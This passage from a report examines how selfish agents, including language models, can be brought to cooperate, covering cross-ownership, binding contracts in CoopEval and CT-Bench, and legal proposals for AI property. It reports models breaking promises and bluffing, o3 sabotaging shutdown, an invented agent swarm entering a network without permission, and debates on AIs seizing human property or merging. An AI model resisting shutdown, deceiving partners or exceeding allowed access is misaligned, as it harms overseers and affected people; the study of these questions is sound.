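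Ownership stakes also connect the leading AI developers. Google, which makes the Gemini models, owned about 14% of its competitor Anthropic in early 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and the next month agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. In February 2026 Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, announced an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

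Most of these stakes go only one way. If Google takes business worth $1 in profit from Anthropic, Google loses 14 cents through its Anthropic shares, so it has a small reason to hold back. Anthropic owns none of Google, so it has no such reason. Google's stake also came without votes or a board seat, so Google could not use it to make Anthropic compete less.

Competition authorities have mostly worried about other risks. FTC staff warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and give cloud companies sensitive information about their rivals. Two months later, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had gained influence over OpenAI but not control. Profit weights can rise well before anyone has control,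 so a test based on control can miss the increase.

### Japan's mutual shareholdings

Shares affect an agent's incentives only while it holds them. Suppose A and B have each given the other 40% of their payoff, which is more than enough to make both cooperate. Before they play, A sells its claim on B to an unsuspecting buyer for 0.8, which is 40% of the 2 that B is expected to earn. A then defects, earns 3, and keeps 60% of it, or 1.8. A ends up with 2.6 in total, compared with 2 if it had cooperated.

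Japanese companies tried to hold on to each other's shares for decades. After the Second World War, the occupation authorities broke up the *zaibatsu*, which were family-controlled business groups, and sold their shares to the public. Managers worried about takeovers, so banks, insurers, suppliers and customers bought stakes in each other. They bought more when Japan began opening its stock market to foreign investors in the late 1960s. Each stake was typically only a few per cent, but together the friendly shareholders could often stop a hostile buyer. Partners generally understood that neither would sell without talking to the other first.

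This worked well while share prices were rising. After the stock market crashed in 1990, banks needed money to cover bad loans. New accounting rules made companies report the shares at their market value, so a fall in a partner's share price showed up in their accounts. A law passed in 2001 also limited the shares a bank could own. Mutual shareholdings fell from about 18% of the stock market's value in the late 1980s to less than 8% in the early 2000s. In 2015, a new corporate governance code asked companies to justify the stakes they still had.

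Once some companies started selling their shares in each other, others had less reason to keep theirs. Suppose a bank and a manufacturer own shares in each other, and the manufacturer keeps its stake because the bank's stake protects it from takeovers. If the bank sells, the manufacturer loses that protection and may as well sell too.

Mutual shareholdings lasted longer than the ten years set by GM's contract with Fisher Body, even though partners were free to sell their shares. But they lasted because both sides benefited, and a shock that hit many banks at once broke up many partnerships. A merged agent has no stake to sell when it needs money.

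Most of these partners did business with each other and were not direct rivals, so the Japanese record is better evidence of how long such arrangements last than of how they affect prices. The arrangements could still hurt outsiders. Corporate customers often gave their business to insurers that owned their shares, which made it harder for other insurers to win it with a better offer. In 2024, Japan's financial regulator pressed large insurers to sell their remaining stakes faster after finding that they had coordinated their prices for corporate customers.

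### Making sure the share is paid

A share is also worth little if the other agent can hide what it earns. Suppose A and B have exchanged 40%, and A can put the extra 1 it gets from defecting into a secret account. A reports only 2, keeps 60% of that, and ends up with 2.2 including the hidden 1, so defecting is again the better choice. Companies have auditors and courts to prevent this. The full-time cleaner in Clean Up didn't need them, because the experiment transferred its income automatically. In a market without an enforcer, the apple pickers could have stopped paying the cleaner as soon as the river was clean.

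Sharing earnings is hardest to enforce when one agent has become much more successful than the other. If A and B have exchanged thirds and later earn 100 and 10, A ends up with 70 and B with 40. A now has 30 less than it would without the deal, and it may have become strong enough to ignore whoever is supposed to enforce it. B could reduce this risk by asking for a smaller share from the start, but if that share were less than a third, the two would no longer cooperate in the original game.

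## Binding contracts between AI agents in experiments

Agents can sign a contract that attaches a payment to each action, instead of exchanging shares of their payoffs. Economists call these side payments. Since 2022, researchers have tested such contracts on AI agents, first on programs that learn by trial and error and then on language models. In these experiments, software carries out the terms, so no agent can break a contract it has signed.

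### How a payment changes the game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, an agent gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other agent does. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects alone must pay the other 1.5. Their payoffs become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now does better by cooperating, whether B cooperates (2 instead of 1.5) or defects (1.5 instead of 1), and the same is true for B. Any payment above 1 has this effect, and because both agents then cooperate, neither has to pay it.

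The payment has to go to the agent that cooperated. If a lone defector paid an outsider instead, then when B defected, A would still get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Two agents that each expected the other to defect would therefore both keep defecting.

Side payments also allow deals that the agents could not reach by agreeing on actions alone. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example in which A can either keep 1 for itself or do something that gives B 10 and A nothing. A has no reason to help, and B has no favour to offer in return. If B commits to paying A 5 for helping, they end up with 5 each. A merged agent that weighted both agents' utilities equally would also produce the 10, but A would get nothing and would therefore refuse to merge.

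### Why the proposer wants the best outcome

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, added a contracting stage to games like these. Before the game starts, one agent proposes a contract that sets payments between agents, and the others accept or reject it. If they accept, the payments become part of the game.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is socially optimal. An equilibrium is a set of plans in which no agent can do better by changing only its own plan. It is subgame-perfect if this holds from every point the game could reach, which rules out empty threats. A socially optimal outcome has the highest possible total payoff, so a merged agent that gave each agent's payoff equal weight would choose it.

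In the two-agent case, B knows that rejecting A's contract leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 1, so B accepts any contract that gives it slightly more than 1. A keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. The total is highest, at 4, when both cooperate, so A proposes that both cooperate and that B pay A almost 1. A ends up with nearly 3 and B with just over 1. A is in the same position as the monitor in Alchian and Demsetz's theory of the firm, who pays the team fixed wages and keeps what is left.

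The theorem guarantees a high total but not a fair division, since the proposer takes almost everything above the other agent's outside option. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) found that a contract designer whose objective includes fairness can learn contracts that equalise the agents' outcomes without lowering overall performance, though a selfish proposer has no reason to offer them.

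The theorem also requires every agent to observe everything relevant, because agents can't make a payment depend on something they can't observe. The possible contracts must cover whatever might matter, and agents can't break them.

Even when all this holds, agents that learn by trial and error may not find the good contracts. They have to learn both which contracts to sign and how to behave under each one. Early in training they behave badly even under a good contract, so the contract looks worthless and they may stop trying it. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in the journal version of the work, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained the agents to play under many different contracts, and only then let them learn which to choose. They tested the method in single-move games and in simulations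 of traffic, pollution and a shared resource.

Contracts helped these selfish learners cooperate, but agents in this line of work only bargained over a number in a contract whose form was fixed, as Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) have since built a search method that automatically finds good contracts for such dilemmas. Language models, however, can propose their own terms.

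### Six language models in four dilemmas

Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and didn't name the game.

The Prisoner's Dilemma had the same payoffs as the one in this report. The other three games were:

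- **Public goods.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot. The pot grows by half and all three share it equally, so a player gets back only 0.5 of the 1 it put in.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns that lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other by 1, until both are at 2.
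- **Trust.** One player decides how much to invest with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

Each player drafted a contract that listed a payment for each action. The players voted on the drafts, and the winning contract took effect only if everyone signed it. They used a similar vote to choose a mediator, a program that makes the move for any player who delegates to it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so neither player risks anything by delegating. Delegation resembles a merger for a single decision, except that each player can stay out of it.

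Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of playing again after each round and could see what everyone had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, players met new partners each round and could see those partners' records. A fuller version also showed the records of the partners' earlier partners.

The table shows the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

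| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

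Without any mechanism, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts had the best average, but almost all of their lead over mediators came from the public goods game. In the trust game they did slightly worse than mediators and clearly worse than repetition. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models, game and mechanism only three times, so small differences in the table mean little.

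Contracts seem to have worked well partly because one good draft was enough. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as would 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players nearly always signed the winning contract, and their last decision was then easy because cooperating gave them a higher payoff. Mediators left more room for mistakes. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, and GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

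The payments could also leave a player worse off than having no deal, because the contracts were always enforced, even when one party should not have signed. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if nobody contributes and 1.5 if everybody does. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than it would get from full cooperation without payments, while Claude averaged 0.85. Claude's result varied so much between repeats that a single bad contract may explain most of it. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice under contracts.

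### Why everyone may still defect

Tewolde and colleagues also proved that contracts, mediators, repetition, and reputation with fuller records can each support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. The theorem does not rule out worse equilibria, such as one in which everyone rejects the contract and defects.

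This can happen because the contract takes effect only if every agent signs. If A and B each expect the other to refuse, neither loses anything by refusing too. In the two-agent version of *Get It in Writing*, B alone decides whether A's proposal takes effect, so the two cannot get stuck this way. The earlier theorem is therefore stronger, but this setup also lets A take nearly all the gain.

Removing the need for consent does not solve the problem. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed in 2005 that players still will not cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each can promise payments without the other's agreement.

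The language models mostly avoided the bad equilibrium, although refusing to sign would still have seemed safe under many of the contracts they signed. Proposing and voting on contracts before signing may have helped, because a player that has just approved a contract has shown that it is likely to sign.

### What happens when the better earners spread

Selfish agents often face competition as well as temptation, as in Shulman's account of the emulation economy. Tewolde and colleagues simulated such competition with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and models that earn more gain a larger share at each step.

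Suppose there are only two models, each with half the population, and one earns 2 while the other earns 1. The simulation multiplies each model's share by *e* to the power of 0.1 times its payoff, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. After one step, the better earner has about 52.5% of the population. The payoffs then change, because both models now meet the better earner more often. Tewolde and colleagues ran the simulation for 1,000 steps.

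Without a mechanism, the average share of the cooperative gain fell from 7% to 2%. Models that defected earned more from GPT-4o's occasional cooperation than GPT-4o did, so GPT-4o died out, leaving the defectors no cooperation to exploit. With repetition, mediators or contracts, the share rose to between 99% and 100%. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the simulation for reputation.

Competition helped in these cases because models that used the mechanism well earned most when they met others that did the same. In one simulation of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B began as the second-best earner and finished as the second-worst, apparently because the partners it had depended on became rare.

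This is encouraging for contracts, since competition could have favoured the agents best at avoiding their obligations. But the simulation only changes how common the six models are, without adding new ones, and Tewolde and colleagues leave open how well the mechanisms would hold up against agents built to exploit them. A seventh model trained to write contracts that secretly favour it might do well in a population that had become used to signing.

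### More information, less cooperation

The poor results for reputation are surprising, because a reputation system doesn't need anyone to enforce payments. Tewolde and colleagues cite a study in which people gave more when a third party would repay them than when the recipient would. The language models instead cooperated much more with a partner they would meet again than with strangers whose records they could see.

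The models also used the records badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. If the partner had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. This punishes even agents that had a good reason to defect, such as retaliating against a cheat. Fuller records should help models distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones, since they show whom the partner was facing, but they made cooperation rarer.

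In further tests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, reputation tended to work better when the models saw fewer past rounds, perhaps because they handle long histories poorly. It also tended to work better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts. Repetition gave similar results in all settings.

### Promises on a coloured board

In all four dilemmas, each player acts only one time after the contract is in place, and then the game ends. Real partners often have to contribute early and wait for the benefit, which exposes them to hold-up. Wyse and colleagues built a board game, CT-Bench, to test contracts in this situation.

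Two players, Red and Blue, start in the same corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Each step uses up one chip of the square's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and both have 2 green chips. A player scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip if it reaches the goal, and 0 otherwise. The shortest route takes six steps, so the most each player can score is 20 + 5 × 10 = 70.

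The 80 boards come in three types. On 20 of them, both players can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

In the main version of the game, players can't hand over chips directly. They promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but they can refuse when the time comes. Wyse and colleagues tested six models, each playing against a copy of itself. Without contracts, the models broke 32% of their promises on average, but Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

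Before play began, the models could spend up to eight turns negotiating one of three kinds of contract:

- **Programmatic trading contract.** The players agree which squares each will pay for. A separate judge model turns the agreement into a structured list, both players confirm it, and software moves the chips automatically. A player that has run out of the chips it owes scores 0.
- **Natural-language contract.** The players agree on squares in the same way, but nobody writes a list. The judge reads the whole negotiation again at each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
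- **Points contract.** Each player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players swapped chips immediately, so nobody had to rely on a promise. Joint reward in the table is the two players' total score divided by 140, the highest possible total. A merged agent that controlled both players and pooled their chips could reach 1 on every board.

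| Contract | Joint reward with promises | Both players finish, with promises | Joint reward with direct swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Natural-language | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 |
| Programmatic | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 |

When players traded through promises, the programmatic contract closed about half the gap between no contract and a full merger. It helped much less when players could swap chips directly, which suggests that its main benefit was making promises reliable.

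The gains also differed between models. The joint reward rose from 0.52 to 0.82 for Qwen-3-30B, from 0.66 to 0.90 for Qwen-3-235B and from 0.72 to 0.88 for GPT-4.1. It hardly changed for Haiku 4.5 or Meta's two Llama models. Haiku and one of the Llamas had little room to improve. The other, Llama Scout, broke about half its promises without a contract but scored no better with one, so broken promises were not the only thing limiting its reward.

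Most of these figures come from one game per model for each board and contract. When Wyse and colleagues repeated the GPT-4.1 games five times, the ranking of the contracts stayed the same, but the results with natural-language contracts varied the most.

GPT-4.1 also played with Qwen-3-30B on the boards where each player needed the other. Without a contract, Qwen kept few or none of its promises, depending on which model moved first. When GPT-4.1 moved first, it scored 0 on average and Qwen scored 8. With a programmatic contract, GPT-4.1 scored 54 and Qwen about 47. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it could take GPT-4.1's help, finish and then refuse to give what it had promised in return, which earned it 51.5. With the contract, it earned about 65. A binding contract can therefore benefit even an agent that would break its promises whenever it could.

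### Why plain language did worse than no contract

On the boards where each player needed the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a programmatic contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

Errors by the judge were probably not the cause. Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved under natural-language contracts and found three mistakes. This check would not catch moves that the judge wrongly refused, but players used around 2.6 squares per game under both natural-language and programmatic contracts.

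The players needed four chips from each other in total, so 2.6 was usually not enough, and they had to fill the gap with further promises during the game. With programmatic contracts, they proposed 3.0 promises per game and accepted 1.4. With natural-language contracts, they proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7. When a model declined to trade, it cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts, compared with 74% under programmatic ones. The models seem to have overestimated how much a friendly conversation had settled.

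Both kinds of contract were incomplete, but the structured list may have made the missing squares easier to notice. The result doesn't show that programmatic contracts are always better, because every square and chip in CT-Bench has a clear label. Wyse and colleagues expect programmatic contracts to do less well in changing environments where the parties can't foresee every outcome. A judge who can interpret a vague promise may be more useful there.

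### What the stronger player gets

On boards where only Blue needed help, programmatic contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and left Red's about the same, so it is not obvious why a selfish Red would sign. Without contracts, no model got both players above what they could earn with no dealings on these boards, and with programmatic contracts this happened in only 6% of games.

Red could have asked for more, because it could finish without Blue, while Blue would score 0 without Red. But nearly half the programmatic contracts on these boards gave both players the same number of squares. A fair-looking split is easy to find, whereas a better deal for Red would require working out a new route and the terms that make it possible.

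Points contracts made it easier to demand points in exchange for help. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red demanded 20 points for letting Blue finish, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. Across these boards, 39% of points contracts promised points to only one player. Red gained most from ultimatums, receiving an average of 7.4 points more than it gave away.

Red's net gain from a points contract also depended on what the players could see. It averaged 12.9 points when two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's chips, position and best route, and 5.1 when neither could. On a board where neither player could finish alone, one copy bluffed or was confused, claiming it could finish by a longer route, and the other agreed. Making a contract binding solves Fearon's enforcement problem, but the players still have to bargain over its terms.

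Bargaining power could also shift during a game. If both squares next to the goal are red, Blue needs Red's help at the very end, when Red may no longer need anything from Blue. Players in Red's position broke about 30% of the relevant promises without a contract. With a points contract they broke 21%, because they could earn something when the other player finished. A merged agent would not have this problem, and a programmatic contract that covered the last squares would remove Red's choice about whether to help.

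### What the experiments leave out

The experimenters told all these models to be selfish. Wyse and colleagues' prompt described each model as "a selfish agent who only cares about your own score", but the Llama models still made many trades that gained them nothing. The instruction suits agents that act for a client, because the client would want its interests put first. The results are weaker evidence about agents that want to keep themselves running, because nothing happened to a model that scored 0. GPT 5.6 Sol chose differently about credits than about shutdown, which suggests that models may behave differently when survival is at stake instead of points. The models in both contract experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may bargain better or find more ways to exploit a contract.

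Players can also transfer points without any loss of value. Tewolde and colleagues note that transfers in practice often do lose value, for instance when the owner of an object is attached to it and the recipient is not. A payment can make up for lost income, but an emulation whose contract requires it to stop running may not consider any sum enough.

The possible actions in these games are also easy to describe. A contract in CoopEval needs only two to four numbers, one for each action, and everyone can see which action each player took. General Motors and Fisher Body would have had to describe in their contract a plant that neither company had planned when they signed it.

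Finally, enforcement was free and certain. If enforcement were less certain, the payment would have to be larger, like the fines for employers of escaped emulations. If a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma is caught with probability *q*, the payment must be more than 1/*q*.

A defector may not be able to pay that much. If it owns only the 3 it has just earned, the enforcer can't take more than 3, so contracts of this kind work only if *q* is above one third. CT-Bench caps payments in points at 20 so that no player ends up below zero, but Tewolde and colleagues' proof sets the payment higher than anything a player could gain by cheating. Outside an experiment, an agent with no property, or one that can move its property out of reach before it defects, has little reason to fear such a payment.

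## Proposals to let AI agents own property and make contracts

In those experiments, the researchers' software enforced every contract. Outside experiments, the obvious enforcer is the human legal system, which already enforces contracts between companies that barely know each other. But a court can punish an agent for breaking a contract only if it can identify the agent and take away something the agent needs. Today's AI agents own nothing, and by the time anyone files a claim, an agent can have disappeared or been copied many times. Several writers have therefore proposed changing the law so that AI agents can hold property and sign contracts.

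### What the law allows in 2026

American law does not let an AI system own property or make a contract in its own name. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the law professor Peter Salib described AI systems as the property of whoever owns or makes them. If an AI agent orders a laptop, its user owns the laptop and owes the money.

An AI can't lead an ordinary company either, at least in Delaware, where the law requires directors to be human beings. Wyoming and Tennessee come closer to allowing this. As Arbel and colleagues point out, both states let decentralised autonomous organisations, which make decisions through software, register as legal entities. Such an organisation can own property, but an AI that helps run it can't. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that software can already control a legal entity through private agreements. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, wanted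 to ban businesses run by algorithms, expecting them to be useful mostly for crime.

The best-known precedents abroad don't establish that AI agents can own property or make contracts. Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a humanoid robot called Sophia, as Cato Unbound's *Citizen Robot* (2018) recounts. It did so as part of an investment initiative, and citizenship alone doesn't show that Sophia can do either. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested creating a class of "electronic persons" liable for damage, but this was a recommendation to the European Commission, not a law.

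### The Algorithmic Corporation

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or A-corp. The article opens with a story set in 2030. A Claude app offers to speed up somebody's home internet, makes 17 copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends out cheap Qwen agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because part of this swarm used a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and the other systems all say they followed their instructions.

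Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems in identifying AI agents. Thin identity means linking each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity means sorting AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty affects the agent that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because an owner often can't predict or watch everything an agent does. Similarly, if a shop assistant attacks a customer, punishing only the shop does little to deter other assistants.

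An A-corp is a legal person, like a company. Humans own it and AIs run it. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name, and it would work as follows:

1. The human owners register the A-corp publicly and give its main digital key to an AI manager.
2. The manager gives other AIs tokens with limited powers. One might be able to inspect network settings but not change them, and another might be able to spend up to $100.
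3. Before making a deal, a bank or supplier checks the token against a public registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
4. Anything an AI does with a valid token counts as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp can't avoid liability by blaming a rogue copy, because the law does not recognise the copy at all.

A copy might sign a contract and be gone an hour later, but the A-corp would still owe what the copy promised. The A-corp would also keep its assets, much as a corporation does when a shareholder leaves. A supplier would not have to decide whether the agent it is dealing with today is the same one it dealt with yesterday.

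Arbel and colleagues leave the problem of thick identity to the AIs themselves. If a manager wants its users to get help and doesn't care which copy helps them, it can safely share the main key with an exact copy. If it wants to be the one that helps, each copy would have the same self-regarding goal and would spend the A-corp's money on doing the helping itself. Such a manager would keep the key and hand out only narrow, temporary tokens. Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI, but an A-corp whose managers fight over its assets soon runs out of money for computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to behave like single agents with coherent goals.

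Courts could enforce a contract between two A-corps, but not an agreement between self-regarding agents within the same A-corp. A manager that gave its key to a treacherous copy would have no legal remedy, so AIs within an A-corp would have to rely on limited tokens and on watching each other.

An agent inside an A-corp would not really own anything either, because the human owners could take out all the money and close it down. Arbel and colleagues concede this, and suggest that owners of a profitable A-corp might let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. They also propose treating the A-corp's survival as what matters, since its property and commitments outlast any one copy of an AI. They admit that an agent that cares about continuing to run might still resist shutdown. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown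 mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told in the prompt that this was their only copy and it would never run again.

A fine also deters an A-corp only if it has enough to lose. Suppose an A-corp with assets of 30 could gain 40 from a fraud that the courts detect half the time. If they detect it, the A-corp loses everything, including the 40. On average it gains 20 from the fraud and loses 15 of its original assets, so the fraud is profitable. With assets of 50, it would lose 25 on average, more than the 20 it gains.

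Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the losses of an A-corp's owners to what they had invested, but would let courts hold owners liable for more if they had put in too little money. They also want the law eventually to make registration compulsory, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to check its credentials beforehand, and people trading illegally would prefer not to check.

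### Giving AIs something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving AIs the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for injuries. They argue that current law puts humans and capable AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other. If AIs had these rights, the two sides could make many small deals that benefit both.

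That argument works best while AIs still want something humans can provide. But Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* (2025) argues that AIs with property would respect human property even if humans did no useful work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, whose total wealth is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then fear being next. People who expect to lose their property stop working and investing, so there would be less for even the winners to buy.

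Suppose an AI owns property worth 100 and could gain another 10 by joining other AIs in taking everything humans own. If it joins, there is a chance *p* that others will later take everything it has. It does better to refuse if 110*p* is greater than 10, or *p* is above about 9%. If humans own so little that its share would be only 1, a chance of about 1% is enough to make refusing better. The damage to trade would make joining even less attractive.

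Assadi's evidence for that damage comes from Soviet Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks seized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and tried to move towards abolishing money. Industrial output fell by about 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so the seizures caused only part of these declines.

Assadi would give property rights only to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, which excludes models like Claude 4.5 Opus. These AIs would be free to refuse work and to keep their wages. A company could then recover its training costs only by building AIs that chose to pay it back, which would give it a commercial reason to get their goals right.

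Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, questioned Assadi about this in episode 48 (2026). Filan suggested that companies might not build AIs that could keep their wages, so the proposal could amount to a pause on AI development. He added that if a company could train an AI to hand over its wages willingly, it could presumably also train it not to attack people. Assadi replied that the law could reserve part of each AI's earnings for its maker. He also said that later generations of AIs might drift away from the goals of the first ones, in which case property rights would be a second line of defence.

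### Could AIs take from humans and stop there?

Filan's main objection was that Alaskans are useful and much like other Americans, while humans in this future would be neither useful to the AIs nor much like them. AIs could take property from owners who produce nothing and leave productive AIs alone. In the example above, *p* would then be close to zero for those productive AIs.

Assadi replied that most AIs would eventually become obsolete too. An AI that helped set a precedent for taking property from the useless would risk losing its own as soon as a better model replaced it. Even an AI that never became obsolete might need weaker AIs, which could stop working for it if they feared for their own property.

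Filan pointed out that the strongest AIs could instead seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. This gives AIs more to gain from conquest than other Americans would have from conquering Alaska, which would not give them more copies of themselves. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy their own computers first, and that an economy would always need small, cheap models for simple work. Both agreed that it is unclear how easy computers will be to destroy. The deterrent is therefore strongest while AIs vary widely in ability and keep replacing one another.

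Humans take land from animals and eat them, which is a harder case for Assadi. Assadi argued that we don't trade with ants because we can't explain an offer to them, whereas AIs can talk to us. Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he understands little of how Amazon works. Filan replied that even a pig has some grasp of not wanting to be killed. Assadi answered that animals don't themselves follow a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered that AIs might one day treat them as they treat animals. But people who work on AI risk have considered it, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat. If so, fear of setting a bad precedent has little effect on them.

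The two also disagreed about conquest. Assadi argued that conquerors rarely take everything. The Mongols, for example, reportedly planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until an adviser persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Assadi's clearest exception is Tasmania, where British settlers had far better technology than the Tasmanians and shared no legal system with them. AIs that developed within the human economy would start with a smaller technological gap and under the same laws as humans.

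Conquerors can still take a great deal. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming. They might then need only about a tenth of their land and would sell the rest under pressure. Assadi called this policy economically rational but did not call it just. AIs following the same policy might leave humans alive with a small part of what they had owned.

Filan also worried that one seizure could set off others. He imagined each AI having a 0.5% chance of attempting one. If there were 200 AIs and their choices were independent, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63%. Assadi suggested that the other AIs might stop the attempt to protect the system they all relied on.

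### Keeping the same law

Robin Hanson had made a similar case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). Someone choosing a country to retire to would look for one where their savings were safe, rather than one whose people were weak or answered opinion surveys the way they would. Hanson expects that once robots are far more capable than people, humans will live on what they own, much like retirees. He argues that humans should therefore care less about what robots want than about whether robots settle disputes among themselves under the same law that protects human property.

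Humans and robots have to share the same law because robots would then need it themselves. They could drop a separate law for humans without losing anything. In a related post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of our descendants alive among much richer neighbours. The neighbours might still outbid them for scarce things such as homes with a sea view.

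In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai objected that AIs might stop needing the law. If they merged into one agent, it would have no internal disputes for a court to settle. It could close the courts and take human property without fearing for its own, because nobody would be left to take it. Dai concluded that if AIs can merge, trying to carry today's legal institutions into their era would probably be futile. Dai added that even if many humans retired comfortably, most of the future's potential would probably be wasted.

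Dai thinks an AI has to coordinate well with others to stay competitive, so competition might also push AIs towards merging. Safety features that get in the way of a merger, such as letting humans shut the AI down, could therefore put an AI at a disadvantage.

Assadi told AXRP that merging seemed pointless, and noted that developers do not appear to average the weights of two neural networks in their products. But Dai's kind of merger combines goals rather than networks, and is meant to save the resources used to enforce agreements.

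The reply in Assadi's essay is stronger. Even rational agents may fail to agree because they hide what they know or can't commit to keeping a deal. Neural networks are so opaque that two AIs could not solve these problems just by showing each other their code. They could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces their agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it that the other lacked the skill to find. Two AIs building a merged successor would face the same danger.

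### Where self-regarding goals help

AIs that want to keep their own property and control have a further reason not to merge, as long as they value that control more than the resources needed to run contracts. A society of these AIs would have separate owners and disputes, so it would still need some kind of law. To that extent, selfish AIs would be safer for humans to live alongside than AIs that merge easily.

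But some AIs may not be self-interested. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, for instance, Claude Fable 5.1 let itself be shut down for the sake of other instances. If models like Fable merged and saved a lot on enforcement, they could come to own most of the economy. Humans and the AIs that stayed separate would then depend on the merged agent's restraint.

Self-interested AIs also need not keep a legal system that protects humans. They could respect each other's property and take everyone else's. Assadi doubts that AIs and humans would divide into opposing groups, because many organisations will contain both. Denying AIs rights could create that division, as slavery did between enslaved and free people before slave revolts.

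History suggests that people can exclude a group from the protection of the law without losing that protection themselves. Under Andrew Jackson, the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. Assadi stresses that other tribes then had less reason to trust American promises, which made later wars worse. But there is little sign that white settlers began to fear losing their own farms.

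A strong enough coalition would not even have to break the law. Like the 49 states in the Alaska example, it could change the rules on who may own property and still honour every contract among its members. Evenly matched members might hesitate to do this. In a coalition of ten equals, any six could later turn on the other four, so each has reason to want a rule that protects everyone. If three of the ten controlled nine tenths of the computing power and trusted each other, those three would have much less to fear.

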